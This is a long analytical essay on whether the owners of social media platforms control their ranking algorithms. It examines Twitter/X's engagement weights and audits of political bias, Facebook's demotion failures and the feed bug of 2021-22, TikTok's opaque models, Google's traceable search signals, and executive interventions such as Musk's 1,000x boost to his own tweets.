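| Action | Weight | Well-liked tweet: probability | Well-liked tweet: points | Mocked tweet: probability | Mocked tweet: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.2% | 0.054 | 1% | 0.270 |
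| **Total** | | | **0.114** | | **0.277** |

The mocked tweet scores more than twice as much as the well-liked one, although a reader is only a tenth as likely to like it. Cutting the weight for replies from 27 to 5 would reverse the order, because the well-liked tweet would score 0.070 points and the mocked one 0.057. Reports are weighted even more heavily than replies. If the system predicts that one reader in a thousand will report the mocked tweet, it subtracts 0.369 points, which takes the score below zero.

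Anyone who could change those weights could therefore strongly influence the ranking. But the weights date from 2023, and they may have been different in 2020, when Twitter did its audit. The file also can't show whether conservatives' tweets had higher predicted probabilities of a reply. Those predictions came from a neural network with about 48 million learned parameters, according to Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. Twitter didn't release the parameters or the data that produced them, so outsiders can't reproduce the predictions.

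The code also contained flags for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and for whether Musk had written a tweet, according to Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. They think Twitter probably used the flags for testing and monitoring. If so, the flags didn't directly change anyone's score, but monitoring can still influence a ranking. If an A/B test shows that a change would reduce Republicans' reach, a team can decide not to launch it, and the scoring formula would contain no trace of that decision.

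### Outside studies after Musk's purchase

Outside researchers began recording the effects of Twitter's ranking nearly seven weeks before the company published its code. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, compares ranked and chronological feeds collected at the same moments from 806 US users in February 2023. Tweets in the ranked feeds were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, which was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the ranked feeds.

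Efstratiou and colleagues used the same data to investigate which accounts gained visibility from ranking and why. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones and counted how many of them would see each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained, even in the feeds of Democrats. The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate how each characteristic was associated with visibility when the others were held constant. Accounts gained if they posted more tweets that stirred up conflict, and they gained most if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them. Leaning right made no difference in this regression.

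This supports the idea that ranking rewarded a style of posting more common on the right. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets stirred up conflict, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account and 12% for a neutral one. Musk's attention can't explain what Huszár and colleagues found in 2020, two years before he bought the company.

Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after all the adjustments, though the paper gives this result less attention than the disappearance of the right's advantage. The measurements are also rough. The researchers used a language model to identify tweets that stirred up conflict, and checked its output against 200 tweets that one of them had labelled. Musk's replies may be a result of visibility as much as a cause, since he is more likely to reply to accounts that the ranking already shows him. Efstratiou and colleagues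 say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

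The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had used before. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party didn't change. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

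Gauthier and colleagues think this is because ranking changed whom people followed. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later turned ranking off. This explanation is uncertain, because only 24% of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If it is right, it helps explain why Meta's 2020 election experiment found so little effect on attitudes. Meta had taken ranking away from people who had already used it to choose whom to follow. Twitter's holdout didn't have this problem, because its members had never had the ranked timeline.

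By the 2024 presidential election, about half the posts in X's main feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. A chronological feed offers no baseline for these recommendations, so Ye and colleagues created 120 test accounts in four groups of thirty. One group followed left-leaning media and politicians, one followed right-leaning ones, one followed a balanced mixture, and one followed nobody. They collected more than 9 million tweets from these accounts' feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. The partisan accounts received more recommendations from their own side and fewer from the other than the balanced accounts did. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* had found a similar pattern among real users on the left. For far-left participants, ranking made the far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible.

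The test accounts that followed nobody saw a feed that leaned right. They never liked or replied to anything, so the lean can't have been a response to their behaviour, but it could still reflect the behaviour of other users. If conservative posts were drawing the most engagement in the weeks around Trump's victory, a system that recommends popular posts to newcomers would lean right even if nobody at X had set it to do so.

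Researchers found an advantage for the right both before and after Musk bought the company, which counts against the idea that his politics created it. He may have increased it, but these studies can't show whether he did, because they measured different things. For instance, Huszár and colleagues counted people who saw at least one tweet from a party, while Gauthier and colleagues counted posts in a feed.

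### The 2026 release

The code from 2023 soon went out of date. TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (2026) says X hadn't meaningfully updated it in three years. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code X used to decide which ordinary posts and advertisements to recommend, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes the post). The first release came on 20 January. The software blog nisalrenuja (2026) mentions no other major update until 15 May, more than 16 weeks later.

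The new system relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The engineers adapted it from xAI's Grok. In the description published with xAI's *x-algorithm* code, they claim to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a piece of information that engineers choose to give a model, such as how often a reader has liked an author's posts, and a heuristic is a hand-written rule of thumb. The transformer instead uses the record of what each user has engaged with.

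The final score is still a weighted sum. dicemanorama (2026), an outsider's guide to the May version, counts 19 predicted actions. Some have negative weights, including blocking the author and reporting the post. The scoring code quoted in the guide names the weights but doesn't give their values, so the 2023 file revealed more on this point. Some hand-written rules also remain. According to CGTN (2026), the system removes posts from blocked accounts before scoring and inappropriate posts afterwards, and it limits repeated posts by the same author.

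X's owner can therefore still change the weights, the filters, and the transformer's training data, but he has mostly given up the ability to change one particular input. Suppose Musk wanted people to see fewer posts by political activists. In a system with hand-made features, engineers could look for the inputs that helped such posts and alter them. The new system has no single number that corresponds to activism. Engineers could write a rule that demotes activists, but that would bring back the kind of heuristic they had just removed. They could also retrain the model on different data, but the effects would be hard to predict.

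But the old system was less transparent to its engineers than this comparison suggests. Its hand-made features also fed a neural network, so removing one might have had little effect if the network could infer the same information from the others. The 2026 change reduced the engineers' already imperfect control over details but left the owner's control over goals and weights intact. The owner, Elon Musk, welcomed this choice, and TechSpot reports his view that improvements to the feed now came from Grok's adaptive models rather than engineers' manual tweaks.

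*Elon Musk admits X needs “massive improvements” after open sourcing new algorithm* reports that users from across the political spectrum complained after the January release that their reach had dropped sharply or that the new algorithm was censoring them. Musk replied that X knew the algorithm was "dumb" and needed "massive improvements", but that people could at least watch the company struggle to make it better.

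Musk's "dumb" remark is weak evidence for the partial-loss-of-control reading. An owner seldom calls his own product dumb, but Musk was answering angry customers and, in the same post, boasting that no other social media company was as open. He may also have meant only that the feed recommended dull posts, which wouldn't show whether X could foresee the effects of a change. Users who suspected censorship couldn't confirm or rule it out from the code. They would have needed either the transformer's predictions for their posts and the weights X applied to those predictions, or a comparison between randomly chosen groups like the one Twitter published in 2021.

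## Records of ranking controls that failed

Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that a post's score had no upper limit, so a demoted post might still appear at the top of the feed. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts scored as much as a billion.

### Halving a billion

When Facebook's software classified a post as bad, it could cut the post's score in half. This pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion, enough to outrank posts with a few hundred. Reducing a score *S* to 300 or less takes log₂(*S* ÷ 300) halvings, rounded up, so a post with a billion points would need 22.

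| Score before demotion | After one halving | After a 90% cut | Halvings needed to reach 300 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 60 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 22 |

"Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019, possibly about the same discovery. Its author found that even a 90% demotion would do little to counter the promotion of some posts, because the engagement algorithms had amplified them hundreds of times. If a post starts with an average score of 300 points and the system multiplies that by 300, it has 90,000. A 90% demotion leaves it with 9,000, still thirty times the average.

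The published accounts don't explain how any post reached a score of a billion. A simple weighted sum probably couldn't produce one. Even if a hundred predictions were all certain and each had a weight of 600, the highest in the published papers, the total would be only 60,000. Multiplication is a likelier cause. If three teams each add a feature that can multiply a score by 150, a post that starts with 300 points can end up with just over a billion, although no team asked for a score that high. The October report describes a similar problem. Its author wrote, "I worry that Feed is becoming an arms race," and complained that different teams were writing code that sometimes worked at cross purposes.

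Once Facebook knew about this fault, it could have repaired it fairly easily by capping the total score or by sorting demoted posts into a separate list below the others. Immediately after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it capped one part of the formula, the weight on live video, at 60. That weight had gone as high as 600, and staff had linked it to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor videos. It is not publicly known whether Facebook also capped the total score.

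More worryingly, the integrity team had been relying on demotions that didn't work on the highest-scoring posts, which were the most likely to reach a large audience. The company seems to have improved its checks afterwards. The documents that Cameron and colleagues indexed include a 2020 explainer on fairly new ways of measuring how well demotions worked overall. In 2021 an employee warned that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because they relied on web addresses.

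The discovery also suggests that removing downstream MSI is a better remedy than adding another demotion. Removing a boost works regardless of its size, while a demotion has to be strong enough to outweigh the boost.

### The "massive ranking failure"

In October 2021 Haugen told Congress that Facebook's leaders "have a hundred percent control over their algorithms". Later that month an Associated Press article, *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021), took nearly the opposite view, saying that "Facebook the company is losing control of Facebook the product". Ortutay can't have meant that Zuckerberg was losing control of the company, since she noted that he held most of the voting shares and controlled the board. Her examples included shrinking engagement among young people and Facebook's failure to anticipate the effects of expanding into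 countries where it had too few moderators.

That same month, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* made this public at the end of March 2022, based on an internal report about a "massive ranking failure". The system was distributing dubious posts that outside fact-checkers had reviewed when it should have been suppressing them, and views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The posts included some from repeat misinformation offenders, according to Silicon Republic.

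The engineers couldn't find the root cause. The surge died down after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed it. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates the bug to 2019, about two years before anyone saw its effect.

The internal report also stated that the failure had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". This figure covers views that were at risk, so the number of harmful posts people actually saw may have been much smaller.

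Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that the company had traced the cause to "a software bug and applied needed fixes". Meta added that the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". Even if this is true, the public can learn little from it about the harm. If views of misinformation rose by 30% for eight weeks and were normal for the rest of the year, the average for the year would rise by less than 5%. Meta's claim also depends on which metrics it meant. When Facebook removed some of its quality terms for a test group, those users were more active after a month, so a failure of demotions might even look like an improvement if Meta measured engagement.

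The single bug behind the Fortune column *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) can't prove the headline's sweeping conclusion. All large software has bugs, and Facebook's engineers did eventually fix this one.

The five months of searching are better evidence of partial loss of control than the bug itself. Nobody has suggested that an executive wanted these posts to gain views, so the usual owner-control explanation, that the company accepted a harm for profit, doesn't fit. Facebook had a demotion that worked in principle and engineers who wanted it to work, but for months they couldn't find out why it was failing. Fixing this bug did not necessarily make the next one easier to find in a feed that combines over 100 prediction models with adjustments by many teams.

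A supporter of owner control could reply that engineers don't need to understand a fault to limit the damage. Facebook had already used emergency measures against misinformation during the 2020 election. If it could have used them again during the search for the cause but chose not to, part of the delay was deliberate.

### A tool that staff missed

The leaked Facebook papers include an employee's post titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!" Cameron and colleagues describe it as a lament for an internal tool that had once helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

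This is a single staff post, the kind of document that Platformer's source warned readers not to overinterpret. But it is good evidence that the tool existed and that the employee who missed it could no longer use it. We don't know why the tool disappeared or whether something replaced it. Nothing connects its loss to the 2021 bug, although engineers would probably have found it very useful then.

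A tool like this could probably have shown how many points a post got from predicted comments, how many from reshares, and which demotions applied. It would have been less help in explaining the predictions, because a list of scores can show that a model gave a post an 8% chance of a comment but not what in the user's history led to that figure. Facebook could rebuild the tool, so its loss is a matter of priorities, but the predictions would still be hard to explain.

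### Ink in a lake

In a 2021 memo that Motherboard published in April 2022, privacy engineers on the team that built Facebook's advertising systems discussed the new privacy laws they expected around the world. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how Facebook's systems used data, so they couldn't confidently promise a regulator that the company would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose.

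European law requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. In an earlier case of such reuse, Facebook used phone numbers that people had provided for account security to inform its "people you may know" suggestions, and passed the numbers to advertisers, but eventually had to stop.

A spokesperson replied that the memo didn't describe the company's "extensive processes and controls" and so couldn't show that Facebook was breaking the law. But company representatives conceded to Motherboard that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data. They said it had some controls, such as a flag that stays with a user's data after the user opts out of its use for advertising. Better tools would need significant investment.

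The memo is about advertising and doesn't show that anyone had lost control of the News Feed. It matters more for Zuboff's theory, in which firms compete to sell the most certain forecasts of people's behaviour. If the company at the centre of this market can't say where its data goes, it looks less like the puppet master she describes.

The theory can partly survive this objection, because a firm doesn't need to trace data to profit from it. A model that predicts clicks from a mixture of phone numbers, page likes and browsing history may work well even if nobody can say which of them mattered. The engineers lacked the ability to keep data out of a system, and Zuboff can argue that a company bent on extracting as much data as possible would have had little reason to build that ability. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who called Facebook's practice a "data free-for-all",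 saw the company's lack of control as an absence of data protection and didn't think it excused anything.

A former employee who reviewed the memo for Motherboard called it a damning admission that also gave Facebook legal cover, since the company could plausibly claim not to know what data it had and point to the cost of finding out. If he is right, Facebook's ignorance was real but also useful. The memo therefore weakens the part of Zuboff's theory that depends on precise steering, but has little effect on the part about extraction.

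This problem was much harder to fix than the ranking bug. In the memo, the engineers wrote that a planned product called "Basic Ads" had to be ready for launch in Europe by January 2022. It would let users opt out of having almost all their data used for advertising, but Facebook still hadn't launched it when Motherboard published the memo. Rebuilding the data systems would be slow and expensive, although neither the engineers nor the company called it impossible.

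### TikTok's engine and brakes

Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who worked on TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC in 2026, "We have no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself." (Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers and learns their parameters from data.) He called the algorithms a black box and said it was hard to make such systems completely safe.

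Ding also said that the engineers didn't pay much attention to what was in the videos: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." A recommendation system can work this way because it learns from viewers' behavior. If people who finish video 4817 also tend to finish video 9032, the model can recommend one to fans of the other without information about what either contains. But before an engineer can make the system recommend less misogyny, someone has to identify which videos are misogynistic.

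At TikTok that job belonged to the content safety teams. Ding compared this to building a car, where one team handles the engine and another the brakes, and said his side expected the braking team to do a good job. TikTok was trying to improve the algorithm almost every week to win market share. Ding began to see more borderline content, which appeared only after users had been browsing for a while.

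By his own account, people change the system almost weekly to gain market share, so they have a good deal of control over it. They can presumably choose what it learns from and what it is designed to increase, even though they can't read the learned parameters and adjust the one that promotes a certain kind of video. The words "in itself" suggest that by "no control" he meant only this inability to adjust parameters, which no bug fix will remove.

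The division of labour is easier to change. TikTok could make the ranking engine team accountable for how its changes affect harmful content, or hold back changes until the safety teams have tested them. The safety teams had to work with an engine that kept changing. Facebook's integrity team had the same problem in 2019, when other teams' boosts overwhelmed its demotions.

TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims in the BBC's report "fabricated" and said it invested in technology that prevented harmful content from ever being viewed. The company was mainly disputing how much harmful material reaches users. It didn't address Ding's technical point, which many engineers at other companies would accept about their own models. His observation about borderline content is weaker evidence because it is one former employee's impression, unsupported by figures.

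### How Google kept its ranking traceable

Google's search engine ranks web pages instead of posts, but it also learned from users without understanding what it ranked. The evidence comes from the antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought against Google in 2020. One Google (2023) exhibit contains slides from a search staff meeting, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* dates to 8 December 2016. In the part on ranking, the engineer Eric Lehman told his colleagues, "We do not understand documents. We fake it."

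Lehman explained that Google could barely understand documents directly, so it watched how people reacted to them and memorised the responses. If people reacted well to a page, Google assumed that it was good. This method failed when a page was new, had recently changed or rarely appeared in results, and then, he wrote, "we look stupid". He was simplifying for a large audience. Another Google (2023) exhibit similarly describes the lessons from users' clicks as "statistical correlations". For instance, if someone clicks on three search results, all three are probably bad, because three clicks suggest that the query was hard.

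Google, like TikTok, relied on users' reactions to items that its software could barely interpret, so it limited what learned models could do. In a 2019 presentation, staff asked, "Are we turning ranking entirely over to deep learning?" and answered no, partly because it was "still a black box". Asked about this at the trial, Pandu Nayak, a senior search engineer, said it would be risky for any company to hand everything over to such a system. "I think it makes it very hard to control," he testified, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023).

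Older methods first cut tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred, and the deep-learning systems then adjusted the scores. One of these systems, RankBrain, processed only the top 20 or 30 pages, partly for fear of losing control and partly because it took too much computing power to run on hundreds of results.

Hyung-Jin Kim, another Google engineer, described the rest of the system on a call with an expert witness and Google's lawyers, according to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). A page's score depends on signals, which are measures such as how well its words match the query. Kim said that engineers had built almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and a language model called DeepRank, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". By his account, Microsoft had relied more on machine learning in its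 rival search engine, Bing, and found faults harder to locate.

For most signals, "by hand" meant that engineers fitted a curve to data from clicks, page content and human ratings, not that they picked every number. The curve was often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at the top, which limits how much a signal can add to the score however extreme the input. Facebook's total score had no upper limit in 2019.

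Google also had the kind of tool that Facebook's employee lacked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Nayak typing a query and opening an internal window that listed the ten results with each one's score on every main signal. He could also compare any two results to see which signals had put one above the other. With such a tool, an engineer investigating a surge of bad results can at least see which signal is responsible.

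Google had an interest in giving this account. The plaintiffs wanted it to share data with competitors, so its engineers had reason to emphasise years of skilled manual work over the advantage of having billions of clicks. They were not under oath on either call. The second set of slides, written for colleagues, calls learning from logs of users' behaviour "the main mechanism behind ranking". But the 2019 presentation was also internal, and the reason it gives for holding deep learning back matches what the engineers said later.

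Traceable signals were more useful to Google because it did not judge its changes by clicks alone. Nayak testified that experiments on live users could be "extremely misleading", since people click on clickbait and demoting it can therefore look like a loss. In the morning session, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) transcribed separately, he said that improving page quality tended to make the results of live experiments slightly worse. Google's main measure was a score from 0 to 100 based on the judgements of about 16,000 human raters. He illustrated the scale by saying that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

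Facebook's MSI was a much poorer check on the ranking, because it counted the same comments that the feed was encouraging. Google's raters also had weaknesses. According to an internal document, they had only a few minutes to grasp a topic that some users had known for years. Nayak replied that, on average, people used search more when the raters' score improved.

None of this prevented bad results. Nayak mentioned reports that Google had returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur". Google then changed its system so that reliable results came first. Being able to trace a fault helps engineers repair it once someone notices it, but doesn't ensure that they notice it before the public does.

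Google's engineers could not fully explain their learned models either. When the government's lawyer asked what DeepRank had learned about language and the world, Nayak said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". Some opacity seems inherent in large neural networks, given the methods these engineers had. But a firm can choose how much of its ranking to leave to such a network, and Google left only part. TikTok and X could in principle do the same, but they might then recommend less appealing posts and lose users to a rival that accepted the opacity.

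Google's approach would also be harder to apply to a social feed. A rater can judge whether a page answers a question about opening hours, because the query shows what the person wants. Someone who opens Facebook hasn't asked for anything, so a stranger has no good way to judge whether a cousin's holiday photos should come before a friend's post about a new job. Raters could still judge whether a post is false or abusive, and engineers could cap scores and keep a tool that breaks them into parts. Those measures would have helped with the billion-point posts and perhaps with the search for the bug in 2021.

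Google may be becoming less restrained about using large language models in ranking. It has tried to recover some transparency by breaking DeepRank's output into parts that resemble the older signals, and Nayak said that combining the two produced better results. But in January 2025 he said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up and giving large language models a more prominent role. If such a model takes over most of the ranking, engineers will need a new way to find out what to fix when something breaks.

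## Cases where owners and executives moved the ranking

The best evidence for owner control comes from cases where people decided who should see more or less of something and the software largely carried out the decision. Executives at Facebook and Twitter have ordered changes to how whole categories of posts or one person's posts are ranked, and TikTok's staff can promote a single video. Facebook cut the weight on live video almost at once in January 2021, although its engineers needed about five months to fix a bug that spread misinformation in 2021 and 2022.

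### Emergency measures after the Capitol riot

Facebook imposed emergency restrictions around the 2020 election and then withdrew some of them. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it hurriedly restored safeguards it called "Break the Glass". It also cut the maximum weight on live video from 600 to 60, as Merrill and Oremus report.

For a broadcast with the highest weight, the cap cut the points from the live-video term by 90%. In an invented example, a livestream gets 500 points from that term and 100 from everything else, so it ranks above an ordinary post with 300. Under the cap it gets 50 + 100 = 150 and drops below that post. No published number shows how far views of live video fell, and Facebook didn't answer the Post's questions about the weight. Who ordered the cap is also unclear.

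A 2021 Facebook memo describes a related measure that limited live videos the company's software predicted might be about the election. The writer claimed that this had helped stop harmful videos from going viral, but admitted that it also affected "a lot of entirely normal and reasonable content", some of it unrelated to the election. Facebook could limit a whole category of videos within days, but its software couldn't pick out only the dangerous ones.

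In November 2020 Facebook made an emergency change to its ranking to improve what it called "news ecosystem quality". *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* cites an outside analysis of browsing by 1.3 million US desktop users, which found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell but those publishers' month-over-month traffic hardly changed. The publishers may have found readers elsewhere, or the change may have been too brief to affect a monthly total.

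According to the memo, Facebook withdrew its emergency measures only after "careful data-driven analysis" and a return to more normal conditions. It kept some until February 2021 and made others permanent, such as no longer recommending political groups. Facebook could turn the safeguards on and off, but its analysis before January, however careful, misjudged how long the calm would last, and it had to restore safeguards it had already removed.

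### Less politics in the feed

Three weeks after the riot, Zuckerberg told investors that people did not want "politics and fighting to take over their experience", as Social Media Today reports. On 10 February, Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon in the United States. Anna Stepanov had earlier recorded Zuckerberg's refusal to widen the downstream MSI fix. The tests announced that August reduced the emphasis on predicted comments and shares and gave more weight to predicted negative feedback. Stepanov and Gupta warned publishers that their traffic might suffer.

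Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out* quotes an internal document, obtained by the Journal, that describes a more drastic change: "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" for a predicted comment or share. In the invented example of the dog photo and the political attack, this would cut the political post's score from 1.45 points to 0.05, leaving only its points for likes. Staff considered the approach "defensible" because it didn't require Facebook to judge viewpoints. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that two other platforms at their workshop also ranked civic and health posts differently from other posts.

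Zuckerberg went further in late 2021, according to people familiar with the discussions whom The Wall Street Journal cited in January 2023. He and Meta's board had grown tired of accusations of bias and censorship. They considered several options and chose the most drastic, telling staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

Facebook tried muting political content in the United States and Canada, with several unwanted results. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Users complained more about misinformation, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* reports that engagement for traditional outlets fell by 40% to 60% and that Zuckerberg ended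 the programme by the end of June.

Facebook kept the milder version and in July 2022 applied the reduced emphasis on comments and shares worldwide. Politics had made up 6% of what people saw in the feed around the 2020 election, and Meta estimated that it now made up less than 3%. A Meta spokeswoman said in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2023) that the company had made "changes that reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want".

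Meta's own research only partly supports that statement. Users in the tests reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable. But Meta had been warned in an internal presentation that most users wanted as much civic content as they were getting, or more, and mainly disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Meta roughly halved the amount of politics in the feed, but the share of US users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60%.

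### Reactions to news from 2020 to 2025

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* examines the same period from outside the company. The researchers collected more than 5 million posts by 40 US news organisations, along with nearly 8 billion reactions to those posts. They used software to find the dates when the level or trend of reactions changed, then estimated the average number of reactions per post in each period between those dates. The right-hand column below lists changes Facebook made during each period.

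| Period | Average reactions per news post | Change at Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | First small tests of less political content |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Tests in more countries |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Less weight on comments and shares worldwide |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Steps to avoid several political posts in a row |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | News ban in Canada |
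| April to December 2024 | 633 | User setting for political content |
| From December 2024 | 1,193 | End of the reduction |

Reactions fell by 78% from the first period to the lowest one. The first period included a presidential election and much of the pandemic, so starting there makes the fall look larger. Measured from the average of 1,551 in the two years before it, the fall is about two-thirds. That is still a very large drop, and the news organisations weren't posting less.

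The researchers compared the news pages with 21 others, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Reactions to these pages rose by 78% while reactions to news fell, so a general decline in Facebook use probably doesn't explain the fall. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if Facebook had left the ranking alone. The space that politics used to fill could explain only a small part of the rise. If politics fell from 6% of views to 3% and everything else shared the gain equally, other posts would get about 3% more views (97 ÷ 94 = 1.03). Something else must have helped the other pages, and nobody knows whether it would have helped news too.

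Reactions are also an imperfect stand-in for views. Facebook had stopped ranking political posts higher for the comments and shares they were likely to attract, so the news that people still saw may have been less provocative. In that case, reactions would have fallen faster than views.

The study and the Journal's report differ on which outlets lost most. The Journal reported that good publishers had lost more views than less trusted ones, while the researchers found that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, until all the outlets had similarly low numbers. The Journal's report covered one severe demotion, which ended in June 2022, and used Facebook's own measurements of views. The researchers followed several changes over four years and used outside ratings of quality. Both findings could be right, in which case whether good or low-quality publishers lost more depended on how Facebook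 reduced political content.

### The return of politics

Meta reversed the policy on 7 January 2025, after four years of limiting political content. Meta says in *Our Approach to Political Content* that it will treat politics more like other subjects and may again recommend political posts from accounts that people don't follow. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, said that many users wanted this content. He added, according to The Washington Times (2025), that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around what is political.

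In November 2023 Mark Zuckerberg posted about his knee surgery and got little response, because Facebook was limiting health posts to slow the spread of false claims. The Daily Beast's *Mark Zuckerberg Scrapped Meta Policy After Knee Surgery Post Failed* summarises a Journal report that traces Meta's policy changes of January 2025 to his disappointment with the response. I doubt this is the full explanation, since the changes came between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. But it is a good example of a limit on a broad category affecting a post that nobody meant to hide.

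In the United States, Meta also turned off software that identified likely hoaxes so that their reach could be limited. The company's own analyses had found that the software could cut that reach by more than 90%, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Meta declined to comment on the change. In 2019 Facebook had discovered that some of its demotions didn't work on the highest-scoring posts. By 2025 it had a remedy that worked by its own measurements, so any increase in hoaxes after it stopped using that remedy was foreseeable.

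Average reactions to news nearly doubled after a turning point that the researchers' software dates to 9 December 2024, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new ranking or the turbulent start of Trump's presidency caused those gains. The likely range for the turning point runs from 11 November to 12 January, so the change could have begun before Meta's announcement.

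### A factor of 1,000 for Elon Musk

In February 2023 Joe Biden and Elon Musk both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions, and Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* draws on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. It reports that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers, and that his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

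By Monday afternoon they had deployed code that multiplied the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000. The code also let his tweets bypass the filters meant to select the best content and the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. The multiplier was large enough to outweigh almost anything the models predicted. The mocked tweet in the earlier invented example scored 0.277, and a Musk tweet with an original score of 0.0003 would have beaten it with 0.3.

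After Twitter boosted Musk's tweets, more than 90% of his followers saw them, by one internal estimate. People opened the app to find a dozen or more of his posts and replies. After an uproar, Musk promised adjustments to the "algorithm" (his quotation marks). Platformer reports that the company reduced the boost but did not remove it.

The engineers never established why Musk's tweets had been doing badly. Many people had blocked or muted him, and some internal estimates suggested that his tweets appeared only about half as often as they should have. Staff spent the night testing explanations, but the multiplier didn't require one. An owner can override a ranking system that his engineers can't explain, at least for one account.

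Musk called the article "bogus" and said he was going after a "disgruntled employee" who had leaked the story, according to Fortune (2023). In a tweet included in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), he said that six months of data on his likes and views disproved the claim, and he mentioned a bug with a brief effect. Six months of data would be a poor way to detect a boost that ran at full strength for only a day or two. A bug could have filled the feed with his tweets, but it wouldn't explain the documents and interviews behind Platformer's report.

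Fortune (2024) later tested whether Musk still had an advantage. It created 12 X accounts that didn't follow him, and all of them saw his posts within two sessions. His posts appeared in about 90% of sessions. The result is consistent with a continuing boost, but a system that recommends popular posts to new users might also show them many of his posts shortly before an election in which he was campaigning. To distinguish between these explanations, Fortune would have needed to compare him with other accounts that attract as much engagement.

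### TikTok's heating tool

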